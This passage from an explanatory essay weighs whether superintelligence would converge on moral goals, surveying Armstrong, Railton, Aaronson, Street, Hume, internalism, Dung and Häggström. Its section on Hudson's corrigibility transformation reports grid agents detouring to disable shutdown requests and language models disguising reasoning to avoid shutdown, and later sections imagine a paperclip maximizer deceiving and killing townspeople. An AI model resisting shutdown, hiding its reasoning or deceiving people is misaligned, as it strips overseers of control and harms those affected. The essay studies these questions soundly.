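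### Builders who would try to prevent it

Armstrong's argument against convergence starts with the machine's builders, who are less likely to achieve their own goals if the machine's goal drifts. If builders with immoral purposes suspected that every superintelligence eventually adopted moral goals, they would program theirs not to care about morality and do all they could to keep it that way. An AI designing its own successor would have the same reason to take precautions.

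Someone who believes in convergence therefore has to accept that a superintelligence with almost any goal is possible, that someone with that goal could build a superintelligence, and that every attempt to give it the goal would still fail, even if the builder knew about the convergence and guarded against it. Armstrong considers this very unlikely.

This argument has the same weakness as Armstrong's list of what a critic must accept. If some law about minds made a lasting immoral goal impossible, the failure of every builder would follow from it. Armstrong does show that convergence has to be something like a law, because determined builders could work against a mere tendency for intelligent agents to grow kinder.

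Armstrong also asks why builders who failed to install the goals they intended should all fail in the same way. Bugs and accidents usually produce varied results, so if designers cannot reliably install the goals they want, we should expect a wider variety of goals, including many that nobody wanted. Armstrong admits that his argument is weaker against the claim that there are *some* goals human builders cannot install.

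### What builders can prove about a changing machine

Builders who want to prevent drift would like to predict how a self-modifying machine will change. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying program, whether a given property of its behaviour will survive the modification. The result follows from Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

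The paper states that this does not make self-modifying systems unsafe. This also does not rule out proofs about particular designs, such as Everitt and colleagues' proof about realistic agents. A machine could also accept only changes it can prove harmless. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine works this way, and Hibbard quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that the machine would rewrite its utility function only after proving the rewrite useful according to the current one. Such a machine might have to reject many improvements it could not verify.

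A less careful machine could damage itself. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Wang and colleagues that changes that raise an agent's expected performance can also reduce its ability to learn from later evidence. Such damage might well impair a paperclip maximizer, but it has no particular tendency to make a machine kinder.

Builders may instead want a machine that lets them change its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) shows how to construct one. Its example is an agent that has to cross a grid tile where it may receive a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables these requests. The agent makes a detour to press the button if the designers punish it for refusing requests, and goes out of its way to trigger requests if they reward it for accepting them.

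Hudson's solution is to give the agent a free option to refuse, and then to reward each action according to how well it *would* have served the original goal if the agent had refused. A small bonus for accepting breaks the tie. The agent looks no further ahead than this immediate reward. With made-up values and a bonus of 0.1, the choices look like this:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
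|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse shutdown | **10** | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept shutdown | 5 | **10.1** |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and lets people stop it. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal under which it doesn't matter in itself which goal the agent has. If an action also has roughly the same effects whichever goal the agent has, the new agent achieves the original goal as well as the old agent did until an update arrives. Other ways of blocking updates must have at least a small downside for the agent, or it could use them freely. In his grid experiments, agents resisted updates after standard training but accepted them when he used the transformation. When he applied the idea to language models using only prompts, they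 became much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid shutdown.

If Hudson is right, an agent can be very capable without defending its goal, so intelligence does not inevitably lead to goal preservation. Whether a machine preserves its goal depends largely on how its builders tell it to score the future. Builders who wanted a paperclip maximizer that resisted changes to its goal could leave out the transformation, while those who included it would get a machine that adopted any goal its operators sent, good or bad.

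## Whether greater intelligence brings moral knowledge

The build argument's third premise is that nothing the world model learns replaces the objective. Moral facts threaten this premise only if a superintelligence would come to know them. The claim that it would can seem too obvious to need an argument, since it would be odd for a mind to master physics and miss the fact that torture is wrong.

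A superintelligence that deals with people will clearly learn what they think about right and wrong, because their opinions help to predict their behaviour. It will also know philosophers' arguments. But it could know everyone's moral opinions without having any moral knowledge, just as a historian can know exactly what the Aztecs believed about their gods without knowing anything about gods. The dispute is about whether it would find out which of those moral opinions are true.

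### Morality as one more subject

In *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that a mind able to reason about everything else could also reason about morality. He finds the idea that a superintelligence might gain only instrumental rationality, or skill at getting what it wants, as implausible as one that reasons well about everything except black holes. He argues that the machine would surely know the calculus it needed to take over the world, and also that there can't be a married bachelor. If it can learn these truths, even though no camera can detect a number or an impossibility, he thinks it can learn moral truths too.

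Bentham's Bulldog finds a precedent in human history. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but it gave them a general ability to reason, which they used to work out that Parfit's man, who ignores pain on future Tuesdays, is irrational. To people who say they can easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer, Bentham's Bulldog replies that they can just as easily imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it rejects. A few clever people do reject evolution, but nobody expects a superintelligence to do so.

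He gives moral realism an 85% chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis about 50%. If the thesis can be false only when realism is true, then its chance of being false given realism is about 59% (0.50 ÷ 0.85). On his estimates, even someone convinced of realism should think the thesis only somewhat more likely to be false than true.

The comparisons with black holes and evolution are weaker than the one with mathematics. Black holes bend light and evolution left fossils, so a good reasoner who looks at the evidence will tend to move towards the truth about both. Moral facts may leave no such traces, but mathematical facts don't either, so the argument depends mostly on the comparison with mathematics.

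### Railton's hypothesis

The philosopher Peter Railton has a different reason to expect intelligence and moral understanding to develop together. He thinks the same kind of learning may produce both. In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) draws on research with infants to argue that children could acquire moral understanding without an innate moral faculty, through general processes such as learning what causes what and simulating how other people feel.

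Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, applies the idea to machines. He describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to notice and "respond appropriately" to whatever matters ethically in an act, its results or the people involved. He hypothesizes that this capacity and the capacity to respond to evidence depend on each other as they develop. If so, designers could not easily remove a machine's ethical sensitivity without seriously damaging its ability to respond to evidence. Dung points out that if Railton is right, most possible superintelligences might be moral, though Railton does not claim that all of them would be.

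Part of Railton's evidence is that psychopaths not only lack concern for others but also have cognitive deficits. If moral sensitivity were separable from the rest of cognition, one would expect people who lacked it to think normally about everything else.

This is good evidence about human brains, in which one emotion may serve several functions. Someone who barely feels fear might be slow to learn from punishment and also slow to notice that other people are afraid. A machine, by contrast, could learn from punishment through a numerical penalty unrelated to how it treats anyone. The psychopathy findings therefore don't show that the two capacities would depend on each other in every design.

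Railton's definition also combines detecting with responding. A paperclip machine that plans to strip a town for its metal needs to detect fear, promises and resentment, because these affect whether the plan will work. It responds by exploiting them. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might have to be excellent at moral reasoning, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis because the thesis is about goals. He says a critic who wants to undermine the thesis would have to show that a system can learn certain problem-solving abilities only if it has particular final goals. Railton's hypothesis would meet that standard if "respond appropriately" meant caring about people for their own sake, but evidence from one species is not enough to establish that version of the hypothesis.

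### Education and the scientists of the Second World War

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues from history that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with widening their empathy and helping to end slavery. He adds that anyone who thinks knowledge never improves goals ought to prefer that people with different values stay ignorant.

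Aaronson calls the Second World War a civilization-scale test of the orthogonality thesis. The Allies had most of the great physicists and mathematicians, while the Nazis with doctorates were mostly mediocrities who resented their better colleagues. He allows exceptions, including Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan. He thinks the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted more intelligent people.

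The test is seriously flawed because the Nazi government drove Jewish scientists out of their posts and would have murdered many of them if they had stayed. Their work for the Allies is therefore poor evidence that intelligence had made them good. Even if intelligent people do prefer good causes, this may be because they began with ordinary human sympathies and understood better than others what the Nazis were doing.

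The same goes for education. One commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post gives the example of a child who does not realise that stealing hurts the victim. Learning this may change the child's behaviour, because the child already cares about not hurting people, but it would not change a psychopath's. Much of the moral progress that Aaronson describes could have happened this way, as people learned more about the lives of those they had mistreated. Such progress requires knowledge of ordinary facts and some concern for others, and a paperclip maximizer could have the knowledge without the concern.

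Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a person with an IQ of 180 can care mostly about heroin, but he thinks that separating intelligence from good goals usually takes effort. He calls this the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He was less sure by 2025, when he wrote in a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he did not know whether an AI's goals would be orthogonal to its abilities in the sense that matters in practice. In the comments, he put the question in human terms, asking whether having a PhD makes a person any less likely to become a Nazi.

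### Philosophical ability

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, suggested that self-improvement might require "philosophical ability", which would also settle a machine's goals. In his comments on Armstrong's draft, he supported this with an example about how agents make decisions.

The example relies on Newcomb's problem. Suppose a paperclip machine can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing a thousand paperclips. It chooses on Tuesday, but on Monday a reliable predictor examines it and puts a million paperclips in the closed box only if it predicts that the machine will take that box alone. A machine that considers only what its choice will cause takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in the closed one. The predictor has usually foreseen this, so the machine usually gets only a thousand paperclips.

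If this machine hears about the game on Sunday, it can do better by rewriting itself to leave the thousand behind, because the rewrite will cause the predictor to fill the box. The rewrite can't affect predictions made before it, so the machine has no such reason to change how it responds to them and will keep losing those games. Dai worries that a machine will get stuck with a patched version of its old decision method if it changes methods only when the old one recommends it. A machine with philosophical ability might see that the old method was wrong from the start.

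Armstrong asked whether anyone would find the idea plausible if it were stated in terms of "mathematical ability" instead. Dai answered that "How should I decide?" and "What should I want?" are both questions about what one ought to do. Among humans, animals, existing programs and idealised utility maximizers, those that can improve their decision theory by philosophical reasoning also tend to choose their goals that way.

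That correlation is weak evidence, because humans are the only clear example of minds that do either. Human philosophers have also separated the two questions. The decision theories they designed to win at Newcomb's problem work with any utility function, so a designer could install one in a machine that wants paperclips. Dai can reply that designers can't install solutions to problems nobody has solved yet, and that some of these may be harder to separate from the choice of goals. This is possible, but a guess about problems nobody can yet describe.

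### How moral facts could reach a machine

On most subjects, better reasoning brings beliefs closer to the truth because the facts affect the evidence. It's less clear how this would work for moral facts. Many realists are non-naturalists, who hold that moral facts can't be reduced to natural facts and play no part in causing events.

Suppose a machine gives equal odds to "suffering is bad" and "suffering is neutral", and then makes an observation E, such as what happens in a hospital ward. Bayes' rule says how the odds should change:

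```
P(bad | E)           P(bad)         P(E | bad)
--------------  =  ------------  ×  --------------
P(neutral | E)      P(neutral)      P(E | neutral)
```

If badness has no influence on events, the ward looks the same either way. The patients cry out, the nurses hurry, and philosophers write the same books about suffering. The last fraction is therefore 1, and the odds stay even however many wards a machine observes.

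Other realists, called naturalists, think that moral facts *are* natural facts, much as water is H₂O. On this view a superintelligence could detect moral facts easily but might not recognise them as moral, just as people knew about water long before they knew it was H₂O. If goodness is some complicated kind of flourishing, a machine could measure the flourishing of every town on Earth without recognising that flourishing is good.

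In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) turns a similar difficulty into an argument against realism itself. She begins by arguing that natural selection has influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks they have reason to stay alive, to favour their own children and to repay help. Creatures that sought out predators and attacked their young would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees, too, seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food. Street asks realists how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent moral truth.

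Suppose the evolutionary forces that shaped human values have no relation to moral truth. Then human values are like a boat bound for Bermuda but pushed around by wind and tides, which would arrive only by luck. A realist may answer that people can use reason to correct their values. Street replies that people can test a value judgment only against other value judgments, together with ordinary facts. If all their value judgments came from a source unrelated to the truth, the ones they use as tests are as unreliable as the ones they are testing.

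A realist can instead say that evolution favoured true moral beliefs because knowing what they had reason to do helped people. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation, which requires no independent moral facts. People who judged that they should help those who had helped them tended to return favours, and this benefited them whether or not the judgment was true. The judgment worked like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. The philosopher Marc Artiga disagrees, arguing in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (2015) that the three main objections to the idea that moral beliefs track moral facts are all flawed.

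Even if realists can answer Street, their answers may not apply to machines. The philosopher David Enoch, for example, proposes that survival is at least somewhat good, so evolution, by selecting for survival, pushed people towards roughly true values. That might vindicate human moral beliefs, but nothing similar would have pushed a machine towards true values if its makers selected it for producing paperclips. If Artiga is right that human ancestors evolved to track moral facts, a machine without that ancestry would need another way to track them. It might treat human moral beliefs as evidence, much as a blind person can learn about colours from people who see them, but it would need a reason to think those beliefs are reliable.

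People who expect *every* superintelligence to find the moral truth therefore need a stronger view, on which reason alone gives a mind knowledge of moral facts. A mind would then believe that suffering is bad partly because it *is* bad. This view is respectable and has a long history, but it leads to the risky prediction that aliens and machines with very different origins will come to agree about morality as they become more intelligent. So far, humans have no such minds to compare with their own.

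Bentham's Bulldog seems to hold a view of this kind, since he says that people discover the goodness of pleasure by reflecting on what it is like. A machine that felt nothing would have no pleasure to reflect on. He replies that a machine able to destroy the world might have to be conscious, or that it might work out the value of consciousness without having any. He adds that it might try to become conscious, just as people would probably try an unfamiliar experience called "shmeasure" if many aliens told them it was good. But people would try shmeasure because they already want good experiences, whereas a paperclip maximizer would try to become conscious only if it expected to make more paperclips as a result.

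### The comparison with mathematics

Realists can reply that this reasoning would also rule out mathematical knowledge. Numbers don't cause anything either, yet a superintelligence would certainly know that there is no largest prime. Philosophers might call the general strategy of comparing morality with other subjects that face the same difficulty *epistemic companions-in-guilt*. A Harvard class handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out a common version. If Street's argument refutes realism about what people have reason to do, it also refutes realism about what they have reason to believe, which is much harder to give up.

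The reply succeeds against the claim that no mind can ever know a fact that has no causal influence. It is less convincing as a prediction about machines, because mathematicians have ways to correct their mistakes that moral philosophers lack. A machine can check its guess at the millionth digit of pi by computing it, and any correct method will give the same digit whatever the machine guessed, but nobody has a procedure like that for finding out whether suffering is bad.

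Moral knowledge is harder to compare with mathematical axioms than with theorems. For centuries mathematicians took it as self-evident that exactly one line through a point outside a given line is parallel to it, until they discovered consistent geometries in which this is false. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post suggests that human morality may rest on similar assumptions. A superintelligence could know everything that follows from each geometry and use measurements to find out which one fits physical space. It could also know everything that follows from utilitarianism and each of its rivals, but it could not use measurements to find out which to accept. Bentham's Bulldog replies to another commenter that when he has a strong intuition that others lack, the best explanation is that they are missing something, but a machine with the opposite intuition could make the same argument about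 him.

A machine could do excellent science while knowing nothing about moral reasons or reasons for belief, even if a realist is right that the two are equally mysterious. It needs reliable habits of learning from evidence, and failed predictions will expose bad ones, but it does not need to know that it *ought* to believe what the evidence supports.

### A brilliant mind that thinks 2 + 2 = 5

The objection that designers might as well give a superintelligence the belief that 2 + 2 = 5 also counts against the appeal to imagination. We can imagine a brilliant mind that wants only paperclips, but we can also imagine one that believes 2 + 2 = 5, so imagining a mind may not show that it is possible.

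In his Arbital entry, Yudkowsky tests the objection against the argument that a mind prefers curing cancer to making paperclips because of causes inside it, so a mind with different causes could prefer the reverse. This is true, but different causes could equally make a mind add numbers incorrectly.

Yudkowsky argues that an agent's reason to protect its goals does not extend to its beliefs. It might seem to, because a machine that thinks the sky is green will expect any future self that disagrees to be mistaken. But a machine with any doubt about the sky's color will want to check a sensor and believe what it shows. A paperclip maximizer has no similar reason to let a sensor reading determine whether it keeps wanting paperclips, since that would not lead to more of them.

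His main answer is that false arithmetic damages planning, but an unusual objective does not. Suppose a machine built to make paperclips can run either two sheds with two presses each, where each press makes 100 paperclips, or one large press that makes 450. If it calculates that 2 + 2 = 5, it chooses the sheds because it expects 500 paperclips, but it gets 400. By its own standard, it has done worse than if it had chosen the large press. A machine with the same goal that adds correctly makes 450, however pointless the paperclips are.

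A planner's arithmetic stays accurate because the planner has to use it. A designer could make a machine answer "5" when people ask it for 2 + 2 but use 4 in all its plans. The machine would still plan well, but it would be strange to say that it believed 2 + 2 = 5.

The same test can be applied to a false moral belief. Suppose the machine thinks that stripping the town is permissible. It can still predict correctly how much steel the town contains and, as long as it knows what the residents believe about right and wrong, how hard they will fight. None of its plans will fail because of its moral mistake, so it will not be pushed to correct that mistake as it would an error in arithmetic. This weakens Bentham's Bulldog's inference from calculus to moral knowledge.

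It doesn't refute him, though, because minds also learn truths they have no use for. A paperclip maximizer would lose little by being wrong about how trilobites evolved, but it would probably get this right anyway, because the methods it uses on practical questions also work on fossils. It might gain moral knowledge in the same way, but only if those methods also work on moral questions, which the realist has yet to show. Yudkowsky therefore answers the objection about 2 + 2 = 5, but he doesn't show that a superintelligence would be ignorant of morality.

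### A machine that knows every moral truth

The build argument doesn't require the machine to be ignorant of morality. In the example of the three plans, the machine was 99% sure that stripping the town was wrong. Even if it were certain of this and could prove every moral truth, stripping the town would still score 900 if *U* counts only paperclips.

The machine could even use its moral knowledge to deceive people. Aaronson observes that in the usual story, the paperclip maximizer has mastered moral philosophy better than any human for this purpose. The machine could anticipate the objections of the town's most thoughtful residents and prepare an answer to each, while knowing the residents were right.

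Defenders of orthogonality can therefore accept both moral realism and the claim that a superintelligence would know the moral facts better than anyone. Their critics then have to show that a machine could not treat the belief "this is wrong" like a belief about the amount of steel in a town, as information that may carry no weight in its objective.

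## Whether moral knowledge would change what the agent does

Some people who become convinced that eating meat is wrong stop eating it, while others continue. Philosophers disagree about what such cases show, particularly about whether a belief can move someone to act without an existing desire. If moral beliefs moved every mind to act on them, a superintelligence that learned the moral truth would begin to act on it, whatever objective its designers had chosen, and the build argument's third premise would be false.

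### Hume on belief and desire

David Hume thought that a belief cannot move someone to act unless they also have a relevant desire. Suppose two passengers both believe that the train to Leeds leaves in four minutes. One runs for it and the other stays on the bench, because only one of them wants to go to Leeds. On Hume's view, moral beliefs work the same way. If someone stops eating meat after concluding that it is wrong, she already wanted to avoid doing wrong, or at least to avoid hurting animals, and she learned that eating meat conflicted with that desire.

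A moral realist can accept this theory of motivation, which is separate from Hume's better-known complaint about deriving an "ought" from an "is". There would then be facts about what everyone ought to do, but only agents who wanted to do what they ought would act on them.

If Hume is right, beliefs do not necessarily produce motives, so one argument that intelligence leads to morality fails. That argument, as Bostrom explains it, is that enough intelligence brings certain beliefs, which necessarily produce certain motives. The choosing program described earlier fits Hume's theory exactly, since its world model holds all its beliefs and *U* is its only desire.

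Hume's opponents point to people who seem to act on a judgment alone. A man may dread visiting his father in hospital, expect no pleasure or thanks, and go because he thinks he should. A follower of Hume will answer that the man must have wanted to do his duty more than to stay at home. Opponents object that a follower of Hume can credit anyone with a desire to do whatever they did. This objection is reasonable about people, since nobody can look inside them and list their desires. It has less force against the program, because anyone can read what *U* contains.

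### Internalism and externalism

Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Externalists deny this. They think moral judgments usually motivate people because most people care about being good, and that someone who didn't care could make the same judgments without being motivated to act on them.

The strong version of internalism that Dung discusses holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily "has a reason or is motivated" to do it. He concentrates on motivation, since a machine could have an excellent reason to spare a town and not act on that reason. Many internalists defend a weaker version. A severely depressed woman may judge that she ought to call her sister and feel no inclination to do it, and it seems wrong to insist that she doesn't really believe she ought to.

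| View | Claim about a sincere judgment that an act is wrong | What follows for a paperclip machine that makes one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong internalism | It always brings some motivation not to do the act | The machine has some motivation to hold back |
| Conditional internalism | It brings motivation if the agent is, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational | Nothing, unless the machine meets the condition |
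| Defeasible internalism | It brings motivation that other things can defeat | Perhaps nothing, if the goal of making paperclips defeats it |
| Externalism | It brings motivation only with the help of a separate desire | Nothing, since the machine wants only paperclips |

Internalism is hard to combine with realism. Realists think that moral judgments are beliefs about moral facts. If Hume is right that beliefs alone never motivate, and internalists are right that moral judgments always do, then moral judgments can't be mere beliefs. Some philosophers, including Simon Blackburn, accept this and hold that "cruelty is wrong" expresses an attitude to cruelty. Blackburn is as certain as any realist that people must not stomp on babies, but in an interview that Häggström quotes, he complains that realists often add little except "thumping the table". A realist therefore has to either reject Hume's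 claim or be an externalist.

### From moral truth to a moral superintelligence

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined orthogonality and instrumental convergence from four directions, including moral realism. He concluded that the objections were open questions and far from decisive. Dung draws an argument from this work that relies on strong internalism, the view that an agent cannot know what it ought to do without being motivated to do it. If this view is true, and objective moral truths exist and are knowable, then a superintelligence would know what it ought to do and would necessarily be motivated to act morally.

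Even if someone could know the moral truths, a superintelligence might not know them. But suppose it did. Strong internalism, as Dung defines it, would still guarantee only *some* motivation to act on them. A machine that is slightly reluctant to strip a town for its metal will do it anyway if the extra paperclips matter more to it, just as too small a penalty for wrongdoing made no difference in the example of the three plans. To conclude that a superintelligence would *act* morally, we would also need to show that its moral motivation outweighs its conflicting goals.

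Häggström's later statement of the argument includes this stronger requirement, a form of internalism that compels any sufficiently intelligent agent to act on the morality it knows. He calls the combination of moral truth, access to it and compulsion by it the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In a footnote he describes how benign a universe that met these conditions would be. Its laws of nature would allow matter to arrange itself into intelligent beings, and would also guarantee that every such being, once intelligent enough, worked for the good.

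He is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks nobody should give it a probability of zero. That possibility lowers his estimate of the danger from AI, but not to zero. He adds that morality might rate some options as equally good, so superintelligences could end up with different goals even under the Tall Order.

### How many philosophers accept the premises

The argument can look stronger than this because its premises have respectable support. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, in which 65.35% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. On moral motivation, 41.18% favoured internalism and 44.80% externalism. Respondents could choose more than one answer. The survey did not ask about moral scepticism, which has few defenders.

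The argument requires realism and internalism together, and these figures don't show how many metaethicists accept both. The overlap could be as small as 6.5% (65.35 + 41.18 − 100) or, if every internalist were also a realist, as large as 41.2%. If the two opinions were unrelated, it would be about 27%. Dung thinks they are clearly related, with realists more likely than others to be externalists, as one would expect given how hard it is to combine realism and internalism with the Humean theory of motivation. If so, the true figure is probably below 27%. Metaethicists who accept both need not accept *strong* internalism, let alone a version in which moral motivation always overrides other motives.

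The post *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?* counts combinations of answers in the public responses to a PhilPapers survey. It excludes anyone who gave an "other" answer about realism, about internalism or about whether moral judgments can be true or false. Of the remaining philosophers, 34% were realists and internalists who thought that moral judgments can be true or false. The post counts the other 66% as accepting orthogonality.

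Commenters found several faults in that last step. Someone can reject orthogonality without being a moral realist, for instance by holding that intelligence leads every agent to value more intelligence. Many respondents may have been thinking only of humans when they said moral judgments motivate. One commenter thought internalism was true of almost all people but orthogonality was still true of AI. The author agreed that these objections mattered and suggested a range of 50% to 80%. That range is too wide to be of much use, and the survey was not about machines.

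### The moral philosopher who does not care

Dung replies to the argument by granting strong internalism and denying that it helps. He begins with the standard counterexample to internalism, the amoralist. An amoralist might be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers, gives students sound ethical advice, and has no inclination to follow any of it. Psychopaths may be real examples.

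Strong internalists usually accept that there could be such a professor, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to act. On one account, which goes back to R. M. Hare, she uses "ought" as if in inverted commas, to mean roughly "what people call obligatory". On another, she has not fully mastered moral concepts. On both accounts, her lack of motivation disqualifies her judgments, however clever she is.

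The same goes for a superintelligence that states that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. If strong internalism is true, the machine did not make a genuine moral judgment. Dung remarks that this "is not comforting". Every widow has necessarily lost a spouse, but if a woman ticks "widow" on a form while her husband is alive, the form is wrong and her husband is unaffected. Similarly, if a machine with no concern for morality classifies an act as wrong, strong internalism implies that the classification is not a moral judgment.

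The reply also exposes a problem with the claim that a superintelligence would know the moral truth. That claim sounds plausible if knowing the moral truth means being able to sort acts correctly into right and wrong and explain why, since intelligence might well bring that ability. But if judging an act wrong requires being motivated to avoid it, then knowing that it is wrong requires that motivation too. Anyone who expects intelligence to supply the motivation as well has assumed what the argument was supposed to prove.

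A commenter on a different post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, made a similar distinction. An agent can believe that there is an objectively privileged system in which an act is wrong without believing that the act is wrong, and it can believe that the act is wrong without deciding against it. The paperclip machine needs only the first belief to predict what moral philosophers will conclude.

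### Internalists who mean something stronger

Dung treats internalism as a conceptual claim about when to call something a moral judgment, not a hypothesis about what such judgments cause. Most modern internalists understand it this way, but his opponents could make a causal claim instead. They could hold that anyone who fully understood what suffering is would be moved by it because of how minds work, not because of how people use the word "judgment". Plato seems to have thought something like this about knowledge of the good. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that objective values would, by their nature, have to motivate anyone who knew them, and found this so strange that he concluded there were no such values.

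The point about amoralists does not answer this, because if understanding suffering made every mind care, the uncaring professor and the uncaring machine could exist only if they failed to understand something.

The causal claim is weak in a different way, because it has to be true of every possible intelligent machine. The choosing program looks like a counterexample, since nothing its world model learns changes *U*. A critic who thinks understanding must produce concern has to say either that no program of this kind could understand suffering or that none could become superintelligent. A program that could not understand suffering could still predict screams, resistance and police, so the town would be no safer. A critic who says that no such program could become superintelligent is disputing the build argument's first premise and needs evidence about what planning requires.

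Human experience is not much help here. Dung compares a machine's final goal to the human drives for food and oxygen, which people do not give up on reflection. But hunger strikers refuse food on principle, sometimes until they die, so a moral judgment can override a very basic drive even while the hunger remains. This shows that moral motivation can be extremely strong in people who have it. Most hunger strikers, though, had a sense of justice before they formed the particular judgment, as Hume would expect.

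Other internalists claim that a *fully rational* agent who judges that an act is wrong will be motivated not to do it, and that an agent who makes this judgment but feels no such motivation is being irrational. This is conditional internalism, and Dung points out that a superintelligence might not meet the condition of being fully rational. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* relies on rationality in this way. It describes a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann, which would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. "If it were really rational," this mind would then start to pursue what is worth pursuing. But that sentence replaces "smart", a claim about ability, with "rational", which includes responding to what is worthwhile.

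Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference ignores any pain due on a future Tuesday. He can still plan well even if, as Bostrom allows, he lacks some sensitivity to "objective reason". On Monday he will gladly accept agony on Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Wednesday. On Tuesday he will mind the pain as much as anyone and want to switch back, so a dentist could charge him for both exchanges. If he is a good planner, he will foresee this on Monday and ask the dentist to lock the door so that he cannot back out. A paperclip machine is in a better position than he is, because it wants the same thing every day and does not need to stop itself from reversing its choices later.

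If rationality requires moral motivation, the paperclip machine is irrational. This is a serious criticism, but the irrationality would stop the machine only if it cared about being rational in that sense, or if its plans failed without such rationality.

### If Hume is wrong

Bostrom gives three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, because he does not want it to depend on Hume's theory of motivation.

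One reply is that the agent has standing desires strong enough to override any motivation a moral belief adds. Suppose that a machine values each paperclip at one point, and that moral knowledge automatically gives it an aversion worth one point for each person it kills. A plan that makes 900 paperclips and kills 50 people now scores 850, so the machine still prefers it to a harmless plan that makes 100. It would, however, prefer a plan that made 890 paperclips and killed nobody. The moral belief therefore has some effect, and the machine is no longer a pure paperclip maximizer. But it would still kill the people of a town for their steel if the steel were worth more to it than its aversion to killing them. This reply fails only if moral motivation outweighs every other desire, however strong designers make those desires.

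Another possibility is that the agent never acquires the motivating beliefs, because it lacks some further faculty that moral insight requires. Bostrom's passage on this begins by assuming that moral facts motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, which *The domain of orthogonality* identifies as a form of internalism. If that assumption is true, no agent can fully comprehend the moral facts and still have making paperclips as its only goal, so part of Bostrom's graph of possible minds is empty. His thesis survives because the graph's horizontal axis measures skill at planning, not comprehension of everything. But a critic can fairly reply that a machine permanently lacking moral insight is less impressive than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

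Bostrom's remaining suggestion is a system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. It would still find and carry out plans that led to a great many paperclips. Someone might object that a system without desires has no goals, and so cannot combine high intelligence with a strange goal. Bostrom anticipates this by offering "optimization process" as a more neutral name, and the choice of name does not change what the system would do.

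Any one of these would be enough, so a critic has to rule out all three by showing that moral motivation is stronger than any other desire, that high intelligence always brings the beliefs that cause that motivation, and that nothing without beliefs could plan at a superhuman level. The Tall Order covers the first two but not the third, because Häggström states it for intelligent agents that know things.

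### A six-step case for moral superintelligence

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* avoids claims about necessity and argues that a superintelligence would *probably* be moral. In paraphrase, its steps are:

1. Moral realism is true.
2. Intelligence correlates with true beliefs, and helps to cause them.
3. The same holds for true beliefs about morality.
4. What agents believe about morality limits the final goals they adopt, since thinking an act wrong gives them a strong reason and motive to avoid it.
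5. So superintelligent agents will probably have final goals that fit their moral beliefs, which are probably true.
6. So superintelligent agents are likely to be moral.

The step from true beliefs to true moral beliefs needs more support than the post gives it. A footnote gives the argument in three lines, but the first line and the conclusion are identical. The first line should presumably say "true beliefs" in general. Even with that correction, an agent whose beliefs are mostly true may lack true moral beliefs, just as a pupil with high average marks may be hopeless at music. The previous section gave reasons to think a superintelligence could be such an agent.

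The author defends the link between moral beliefs and goals in two ways. The first is that an ideally rational agent who judges something wrong has a decisive reason not to adopt it as an end. The second is that a sufficiently rational agent who believes an act is wrong has some motivation not to do it, which other motives could outweigh. The author acknowledges that the second defence would not guarantee a moral agent, and that a committed externalist can reject the link altogether.

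The argument also draws a strong conclusion from weak premises. As one commenter noted, a correlation gives the direction of an effect but not its size. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a superintelligence holds true moral beliefs, and a 60% chance that, if it does, those beliefs shape its final goals. Each is more likely than not, but the chance that moral knowledge makes the superintelligence moral is only 42%. The six steps don't justify figures even that high.

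Another commenter looked for evidence in humans using PersonalityMap, a website whose AI model predicts how psychological traits correlate. The commenter compared scores on the ACT, an American college entrance test, with various statements about doing good and found no meaningful positive correlation. This is weak evidence because it relies on a model's predictions of what people say about themselves, as the commenter partly acknowledged, but it suggests that nobody should assume the correlation exists.

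The author aims the argument at Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals, and thinks it also works against Yudkowsky's strong form. A footnote concedes that it does not work against the weak form, which says that some possible design is a paperclip maximizer. This is a large concession, given the post's title. A tendency for intelligent agents to be moral would also allow exceptions, so the six steps contradict only a misreading of Armstrong's phrase, that intelligence is no evidence about goals. They don't contradict Yudkowsky's strong form either, because it is about how hard a paperclip maximizer would be to design and how well it would perform. The post would have been better as an argument about what goals to expect, because such a tendency would matter a great deal to that question if it existed.

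### Making "do what is right" the objective

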